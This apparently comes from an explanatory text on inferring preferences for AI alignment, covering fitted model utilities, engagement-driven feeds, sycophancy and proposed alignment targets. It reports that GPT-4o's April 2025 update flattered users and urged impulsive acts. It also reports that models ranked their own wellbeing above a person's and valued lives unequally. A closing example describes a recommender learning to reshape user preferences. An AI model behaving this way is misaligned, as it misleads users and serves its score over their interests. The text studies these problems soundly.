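Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices of AI systems themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent because it picks each outcome half the time.

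They fitted the answers with a *Thurstonian* model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. The utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), following a normal curve with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If the two variances add up to 1, choosing x 73% of the time implies a difference in mean utility of about 0.61, instead of 1 as in Bradley–Terry.

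The utilities fitted larger language models' answers better. The largest models had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in utility can produce large ratios. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b amounts to ten lives for one.

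Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems of their own. They could also predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but a model that had only learned how people rate such outcomes would contain much of it too. As models got larger, their utilities became more alike, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. They describe their method as mainly measuring *stated* preferences, since they ask a model what it would prefer and nothing happens as a result.

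Training can change a model's utilities, whatever they represent. Mazeika and colleagues used census data and a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the assembly's answers. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Whether the utilities carry over

Mazeika and colleagues checked that the utilities stayed similar when the wording changed, including after translation into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead. They gave five language models pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall order changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings from different contexts,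 where 1 means identical. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that spread must be chance, since the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. Still, some changes would matter to anyone relying on the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

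Other studies, which examine language models' values without fitting utility functions, show a similar contrast. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' decisions in value-laden scenarios were highly stable when researchers reworded the prompts. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the values that models expressed shifted systematically when researchers described a different situation.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a separate ranking for each context, and that the bare question is just another context. But they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its view of what the user wanted. As with Sen's last apple, the options may have differed between contexts. Choosing the outcome that makes a better school essay is a different decision from choosing the better outcome, so a model with one fixed ranking could answer the two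 differently.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They fitted utilities to seven language models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models judged the entries without being told which third the outcome came from.

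Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Entries written for a cause chosen as harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, so the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

This shows that fitted utilities can predict nearly every choice of one kind and almost nothing about another kind of behaviour, much as a utility function fitted to Maya's diary can fail on a new sort of evening. It doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, since a conscientious translator might do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she merely tolerates. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations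 and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model that ranks one country's lives above another's might therefore steer donors towards the first country, yet write an equally good grant proposal for either.

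## What happens when AI systems are trained on clicks and approval

The feed on Maya's phone also depends on a model fitted to choices, in this case her own. Engineers train the model to predict which posts she will click, watch or answer, and the app puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. Developers train chatbots partly on approval, such as the thumbs-up users give to answers. Clicks and approval are easy to record, and both give some information about what people want. But a system that optimises for them can produce results that differ from what its users would choose on reflection, and researchers have begun to measure the difference.

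### Why a long session can mean two things

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. She may want more, or she may be hoping the host will take the bowl away, and he can't tell which by looking at the bowl. They assume that the company behind the platform, like the host, wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour.

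The user in the model has two parts. *System 1* is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of her. *System 2* looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what she really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app in the first place. Four numbers describe her situation:

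- v, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- W, the value of what she could be doing instead
- q, the *span*, which is the probability after each item that system 2 is interested in another
- p, the *moreishness*, which is the probability that an item appeals to system 1

System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. After that, she gains nothing from the items but can't leave until one of them fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So

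Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected utility would be negative, system 2 never opens the app and both quantities are zero. Suppose W is 1 and v is 2.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
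| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A company can lengthen sessions from five items to eight by increasing either the span or the moreishness. The user gains from more span and loses from more moreishness, but the session lengths are the same. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen to ten items, at which point she gets nothing out of the app, and any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of zero. The company would see engagement rise steadily until people suddenly went "cold turkey".

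Moreish content isn't always bad for her, since it may also be better. If v rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.8p, her utility increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that it falls, and the longest sessions, of nearly 14 items, again give her zero utility. A company that knew only the session lengths couldn't tell when to stop raising p.

In this model, session length measures the user's revealed preference but misses her actual preference. This result assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's own, so it is open to the objection that Infante and colleagues raised against the idea of a rational agent inside the person. The model also assumes that the user can predict how much utility she will get from a visit. A naïve user, like the one who buys a gym membership and doesn't use it, might keep opening the app after her expected utility had fallen below zero. The company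 would then lack the warning that a sudden loss of users provides.

### What it takes to steer an algorithm

Maya could try to retrain her feed by ignoring posts she would regret reading. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this would be worth the effort. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer's songs for longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement favours them.

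Suppose that calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer is worth 4. The algorithm offers the singer first, whatever she does, because so many other listeners want the singer. If she refuses, she gives up 4 now but gets 5 instead of 4 at each later step. Shirali shows that refusing is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. The horizon she needs is the better reward divided by the difference between the two, here 5/(5 − 4) = 5 steps. With a shorter horizon, she plays whatever the algorithm offers, and it keeps offering the singer. If the singer were worth 4.5, she would need a horizon of ten steps.

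A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5, and the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music does, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She can then tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up all the songs it offers in the meantime.

These results come from a model in which users know their own rewards and the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so they don't show how hard it is to retrain a real feed. They do give another reason to be careful when inferring preferences from behaviour. A listener who always plays the singer may prefer calm music but not find it worthwhile to teach the algorithm. Another listener may refuse a song they want to hear because they are trying to influence which songs are recommended later.

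### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the engagement-based ranking algorithm of Twitter (now X) with users' stated preferences. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

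The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. The political tweets it selected also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Across all tweets, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower than the most recent political tweets, by 0.18.

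Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking than with a chronological one. So revealed and stated preferences weakly agree for tweets in general, but conflict for political tweets. The differences are modest, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Twitter's algorithm predicted revealed preferences, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The survey came closer to measuring actual preferences, but neither measured whether reading the tweets was good for users.

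### Likes, replies and headlines

One reason for such conflicts may be that a feed treats very different actions as signs of interest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American users of X with their statements about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The posts of accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The researchers then looked at what people did with the posts.

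| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The preferences people reveal through likes and reposts largely agree with their stated values. Replies agree less with those values, perhaps because people often reply to argue. About 7 in 100 of the recorded actions were replies, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, 7 replies count for about twice as much as 93 likes.

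Someone who replies to an infuriating post reveals that she would rather reply than scroll past, but not that she wants the post in her feed, because the app never gave her that choice. An algorithm that promotes similar posts treats her reply as a sign that she wants them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people. General values are also an imperfect guide to preferences about posts, since someone who cares deeply about nature may still use X to follow football.

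*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) found closer agreement between revealed and stated preferences in six months of records from a mobile news app. For 77% of the 698 users, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests, compared with 55 to 62% expected by chance. But the average overlap between users' stated interests and their three most-clicked categories was only 0.23, where 1 means the two sets are identical and chance would produce about 0.14 to 0.16. Users' statements identified their main interest fairly well but missed much of the rest. The records contain only the latest version of each user's stated interests, so some of the agreement may come from people who updated them after using the app.

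About 65% of the clicks that Park examined came from headline sections. Where the day's personalised recommendations were available for comparison, only 11% of clicks were on recommended articles. Like the choices of Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria customers, a click may therefore depend on where an item is placed as well as on what the person prefers. It also records only that someone opened an article, not that she read it or was glad she had.

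### Why asking is not enough

If clicks are misleading, a company could ask users what they want instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty that each person had rated. The resulting feed was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's feed did. People's considered answers can therefore include the antisocial preferences that Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

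When users rated tweets equally, Milli and colleagues ranked the less hostile ones higher. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The rule relies on a judgement about what is good for society, but only to break ties in the user's own ratings. The choice of tweets also limited the experiment, because the algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

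*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found less sign of this problem. Young American adults had one minute with a mock feed of eight news posts, then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but engaged with both equally. In interviews, they also arranged feeds for an imaginary user. These feeds favoured reliable sources and had about as wide a mix of political views as a feed ranked by engagement.

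The study had only 20 participants, and the researchers excluded people whose coins and clicks agreed, so it can't show how common the gap is. People may also give coins to the sources they think they ought to read. Kim and his co-authors had participants design a feed for an imaginary user partly to reduce this temptation, but a feed designed for someone else may not show what the designer wants for herself.

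The way a company asks matters too, as it did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to the baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Among those who set their preferences through a structured manual process, the figures were 33% and 28%. A survey answer is further evidence of a person's actual preference, but it can be wrong in its own ways, and it can't show what she would want if she knew more.

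### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Chatbots are *sycophantic* when they flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

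OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while user ratings score them 0 and 2. If ratings are added with a weight of 0.25, the honest answer scores higher, 2 to 1.5, but with a weight of 0.75 the flattering one does, 2.5 to 2.

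The tests before release had the same weakness. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

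The company gave this account and described it as an early assessment. Several changes went into the update at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But ratings do leave things out. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether her new song is ready to perform, and it tells her the song is wonderful. She presses thumbs-up because she likes the answer. If the last verse is weak, she would rather have heard about it from the chatbot than from an audience, but she doesn't know about the problem when she presses the button. Her rating is evidence of her actual preference between the answers as she understands them. It doesn't capture her ideal preference, and it isn't direct evidence of whether the praise was good for her.

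### Whether people prefer to be flattered

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested whether people also rate a more truthful assistant higher. They compared four versions of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. After a simulated user had repeatedly pressed for a different answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic. Without such pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

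Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. But the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On a set of questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, while a neutral assistant would do so about half the time.

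The researchers measured accuracy on quiz questions and approval in policy debates, so nobody in this experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its honesty. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants to improve emails they had written. The final emails, graded by another language model, didn't differ detectably in quality between versions of the assistant. That study gives no evidence that flattery served people worse, at least on a short, easy task.

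People don't seem to want more flattery from chatbots than they already get. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, without knowing which. They said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task, and the researchers acted on some of these choices. If anything, participants liked the more sycophantic version less, but the differences were small. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, which the researchers attribute to improvements other than greater sycophancy. These results would make sense if companies had already adjusted their models to the level of agreement users like best. Training on approval could then keep a model at that level, even if a less agreeable one would be more accurate.

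When people can compare styles directly, many still choose the agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company would therefore be wrong to treat their choice as a sign of better advice.

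Feeling understood may be good for people, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. But other experiments have found harms that a user might not notice while chatting. Naveed and Fain cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite Bo and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. The participants who chose between three systems had talked to each only briefly, so their choices couldn't take account of effects on their other relationships that would take longer to appear.

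## Which preferences an AI system should serve

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to guide AI systems, because people's preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances. Researchers agree much less about what companies should train AI systems on instead of clicks and approval.

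### Six targets for one evening

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could aim to follow. To compare them, suppose Maya has an assistant that controls her phone. In the morning she asks it to help her practise more. At nine that evening she tells it to unlock the phone.

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | What it might do at nine |
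|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Unlock the phone |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Work out that she is expecting a message, and show her that |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Unlock the phone and open the feed, as on most nights |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Tell her that her neighbour has no other visitors, and offer to arrange a visit |
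| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Keep the phone locked and dim the lights |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Leave the evening to her, but refuse to help her deceive the neighbour |

A machine may take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and even his food did. A system that understood his intention would have left his food unchanged. But people also form intentions that are ill-informed or cruel, and Gabriel expects fast-acting systems to face decisions about which nobody has formed an intention. For example, if the assistant answers messages while Maya is asleep, it may have to reply to an offer she has never considered.

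An AI system can infer a person's revealed preferences from a record of her behaviour and respond to them at once. The record is least useful in rare situations such as emergencies, which may matter most. Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but a rational and well-informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else. A system that served her interests would not help her harm herself. Gabriel also thinks that people disagree less about the main elements of well-being, such as health, education and relationships, than about which goals are rational. But something can be in a person's interest without her having any right to it, as in his example of stealing.

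Gabriel favours values, because moral principles can assign a role to each of the other targets. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, people may do as they wish unless they harm others, so an assistant could follow Maya's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. But the principle doesn't settle whether the assistant should unlock her phone. Unlocking it harms nobody else, so the assistant should do as she wishes, but what she wished for in the morning conflicts with what she wished for at nine.

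### A machine that is unsure what Maya wants

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue fixed objectives. Such a machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) counts him among those who would align AI with human preferences, possibly through inverse reinforcement learning. Gabriel describes the system as then cooperating with people to achieve the goals it has inferred.

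Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Maya really wants the phone locked tonight. Locking it is worth 4 to her if she does and −6 if she doesn't, while leaving it alone is worth 0. Locking it without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If the assistant asks first and she answers accurately, it will lock the phone only when she wants that, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A machine that was similarly unsure what Midas wanted would have asked whether he wanted his food turned to gold too.

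The assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. At 95% confidence, locking the phone without asking is worth 3.5 and asking first is worth 3.8. If the question annoys Maya enough to reduce the value of asking by 0.5, to 3.3, the assistant does better to lock the phone without asking. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that observing Maya, for however long, cannot justify that confidence without some assumption about how her preferences produce her behaviour. With the wrong assumption, the assistant could become nearly certain of the wrong reward function and then stop asking.

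Her answers raise the same problem. An assistant that takes everything she says at nine as accurate will conclude that she wants to scroll, but one that treats it all as a lapse will ignore her even on a night when she needs the phone to call a doctor. Russell's machine has a better reason to let people correct it than a machine with a fixed objective does, but its designers still have to decide which corrections to trust.

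Collecting data from more people doesn't remove this kind of error. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists biases that remain however large the sample is. For example, the people who supply the data may differ from those the system will serve, and respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Rodemann and colleagues propose aligning AI with explicit axioms instead, because they think people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms but bad at acting on them. Allais's lotteries are better evidence that people are bad at acting on axioms than that they are good at defining them, since some people who violate the independence axiom still think their choices reasonable after hearing the arguments for the axiom.

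### Extrapolating what humanity would want

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) summarises it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. This extends ideal preference from one person to everybody. Part of its appeal is that it leaves room for moral progress. A powerful machine built in 1750 to satisfy the preferences of the people in power might have helped to preserve slavery, whereas one built to satisfy the preferences they would have had with more knowledge and reflection might not have.

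As the word "coherent" suggests, the proposal needs people's extrapolated wishes to agree, and they may not. We have seen that a single person's informed preferences can depend on how she learns the facts, and that Joe might still choose whichever dessert is at the front after correcting all his errors. Billions of people who start from different religions and moral traditions could end up further apart. A defender could have the machine act only on wishes that converge under every reasonable way of extrapolating them. This is a sensible precaution, but it might give the machine much less guidance than the proposal seemed to promise. Everyone's extrapolated wishes would presumably rule out serving people petrol, but Maya's might not even settle whether she should have music or sleep.

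It would also be hard to tell whether the machine had extrapolated correctly. Kazeev and Phan object that the correct answer is defined as what humanity would want, so nobody can check the machine's answer against anything outside the extrapolation. When Railton's traveller drinks clear fluids instead of milk, he soon finds out whether he feels better. But suppose a machine reports that a wiser Maya would sell her piano and train as a nurse, and Maya is appalled. Her reaction could mean that the machine made a mistake, or only that she isn't yet as wise as the Maya it extrapolated. Kazeev and Phan add that if the machine concluded that idealised people would approve of kind lies, it would tell such lies.

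Even if an AI system correctly extrapolated what people would want, that might not justify imposing it on them. Gabriel argues that someone who discovered the true moral theory still couldn't expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Building the theory into powerful machines would mean ruling over everyone who remained unconvinced. People who reject what their extrapolated selves supposedly want would have the same objection.

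### Flourishing by consent

An assistant that aimed at Maya's well-being wouldn't need to know what all of humanity would want. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that work on alignment has concentrated too much on preventing harm. It compares this work to psychology for most of the twentieth century, when psychologists studied mental illness and said little about what makes a life go well. An assistant can avoid every harm on a list and still distract its user or agree with everything the user believes.

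Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to actively support flourishing, which they take to include health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. They suggest that a system with this aim might avoid sycophancy from the start, so developers wouldn't have to correct each fault after it caused trouble. This suggestion rests on an analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced people's psychiatric symptoms, and no experiment with AI systems has yet confirmed it.

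Critics will call such a system paternalistic, and Laukkonen and colleagues take the objection seriously. A system could push its users towards a hidden conception of the good life and present this as kindness. In response, the paper distinguishes guidance that a person has consented to from goals that others define or enforce for her. Some users may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others may authorise one to bring their immediate actions into line with their longer-term aims. Locking Maya's phone is guidance if she asked for it that morning, but an imposition if the company decided that she ought to sleep more.

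This answer works well until she changes her mind. If her consent lapses as soon as she demands the phone, the assistant can't help her on the evenings she was worried about. If it doesn't lapse, the assistant is enforcing a goal she rejects at that moment. A delay would be a compromise. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people set limits that took effect the next day, and Maya's assistant could likewise wait until the next day to end the arrangement, except in emergencies. This would still give her earlier choice more authority than her later one for at least a night.

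Requiring consent also changes what the assistant serves. If it promotes Maya's well-being only because she chose that, and in the form she chose, it is serving her considered preference, and a theory of welfare only helps it do so competently. That may be right for Maya, but it offers less to the woman who has learned not to want schooling, because she may never authorise a system to encourage her to pursue it.

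### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the mistake is to look for a set of preferences at all. They describe the usual approach, which they call *preferentist*, by four claims:

- People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
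- A system aligned with one person acts to satisfy her preferences.
- A system aligned with many people acts to satisfy their combined preferences.

They reject all four claims, but their arguments are brief and support a research programme without settling any one point. Against the third claim, they argue that a person's preferences change over time and conflict from one context to another, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. Fitting a reward function makes sense for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. A driver can say how many minutes a toll road has to save to be worth the fee. Maya may have no such rate of exchange between her music and her neighbour's company. The fourth claim faces the problem of comparing people, which RLHF mostly avoids by pooling everyone's judgements. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure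 of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) notes that this pooling largely sidesteps the question of how to combine conflicting preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A system that teaches music should tell Maya that her last verse is weak, even if she would enjoy praise more. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good human assistant wouldn't confiscate her employer's phone uninvited, but she would keep it out of the way after agreeing to do so. The main advantage of such standards over the other targets is that the assistant can determine how to behave without first working out which of Maya's evenings is best.

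They also depend heavily on the negotiation. Maya, the advertisers and the company that runs her feed have different ideas of what a good feed does, and the company has the most bargaining power. Kazeev and Phan worry that if the parties hold bad values, the procedure will endorse those values. Gabriel explores three ways of finding fair principles for AI, two of which could help here. One is to build on principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. The other is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want safe systems and perhaps opportunities for human control. Neither procedure would produce a detailed job description for an assistant, and any such description would still have to include finding out what the user wants.

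### What alignment researchers assume

Whether preferentism is as common as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim is partly an empirical question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four influential papers and collected 576 others, published between 2016 and 2024, that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

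| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe "values" | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Uses principles as the basis of values | 9% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% |
| Doesn't say which people's values it means | 91% |

These figures support the claim, with two reservations. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The annotators also often disagreed. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 items average about 70%. Two annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, though they agreed about 85% of the time on the questions about preferences and utility maximisation.

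Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into RLHF, so finding it in papers about RLHF isn't surprising. But the method may still influence which values researchers consider. Gabriel suggested in 2020 that reinforcement learning fits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories based on rights. An engineer using reinforcement learning has to turn "respect Maya's decision" into an amount of reward, which a large enough gain elsewhere can then outweigh.

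### Values written as text

Developers also write down standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is a set of such guidelines. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises its own outputs against explicit principles, and the results become training data. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) classes both as "values-as-text". Written guidance can refer separately to a user's request, what she would endorse on reflection and her well-being, whereas a single reward number combines them.

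Edelman and colleagues object that a text of this kind doesn't commit its writers to any account of what a value is, so much depends on how a language model interprets the words. Writers can include political slogans as if they were values, and vague principles have to be revised repeatedly when they fail in new situations. Suppose Maya's assistant follows a document that requires it to respect what she would endorse on reflection. The assistant still has to decide for itself whether that means her morning plan or her request at nine.

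Edelman and colleagues argue that a preference ranking can record an addiction, a passing fashion or social pressure in the same way as something a person cherishes, and that it leaves out her reasons. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships may be ambitious, or afraid of what her family will say. They therefore want "thick" models of value, which would represent the reasons behind a preference and how one value supports another. If Maya opens her phone because she misses her friends, an assistant with such a model could suggest that she call one of them. They concede that the approach is mostly theoretical and has few working examples. It would also need a way to find out people's reasons, and people who scroll from habit may have no reason to give.

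### When the system can change what people want

All these proposals become harder to apply if the system affects the preferences it is supposed to serve. Suppose music is worth 4 an evening to Maya and scrolling is worth 2. The company has an absorbing new feed, and a single evening of it would change her tastes so that scrolling was worth 5 to her and music 1. The system has to choose between leaving her to her music for ten evenings and showing her the new feed.

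| Tastes used to judge | Ten evenings of music | Ten evenings of the new feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 40 | 20 |
| Hers on each evening | 40 | 47 |
| Hers at the end | 40 | 50 |

If the designers score the system by Maya's satisfaction at the time or afterwards, it scores higher by changing what she wants than by giving her what she wants now. Training would favour whatever raised the score, so the system could learn to do this without intending to manipulate her.

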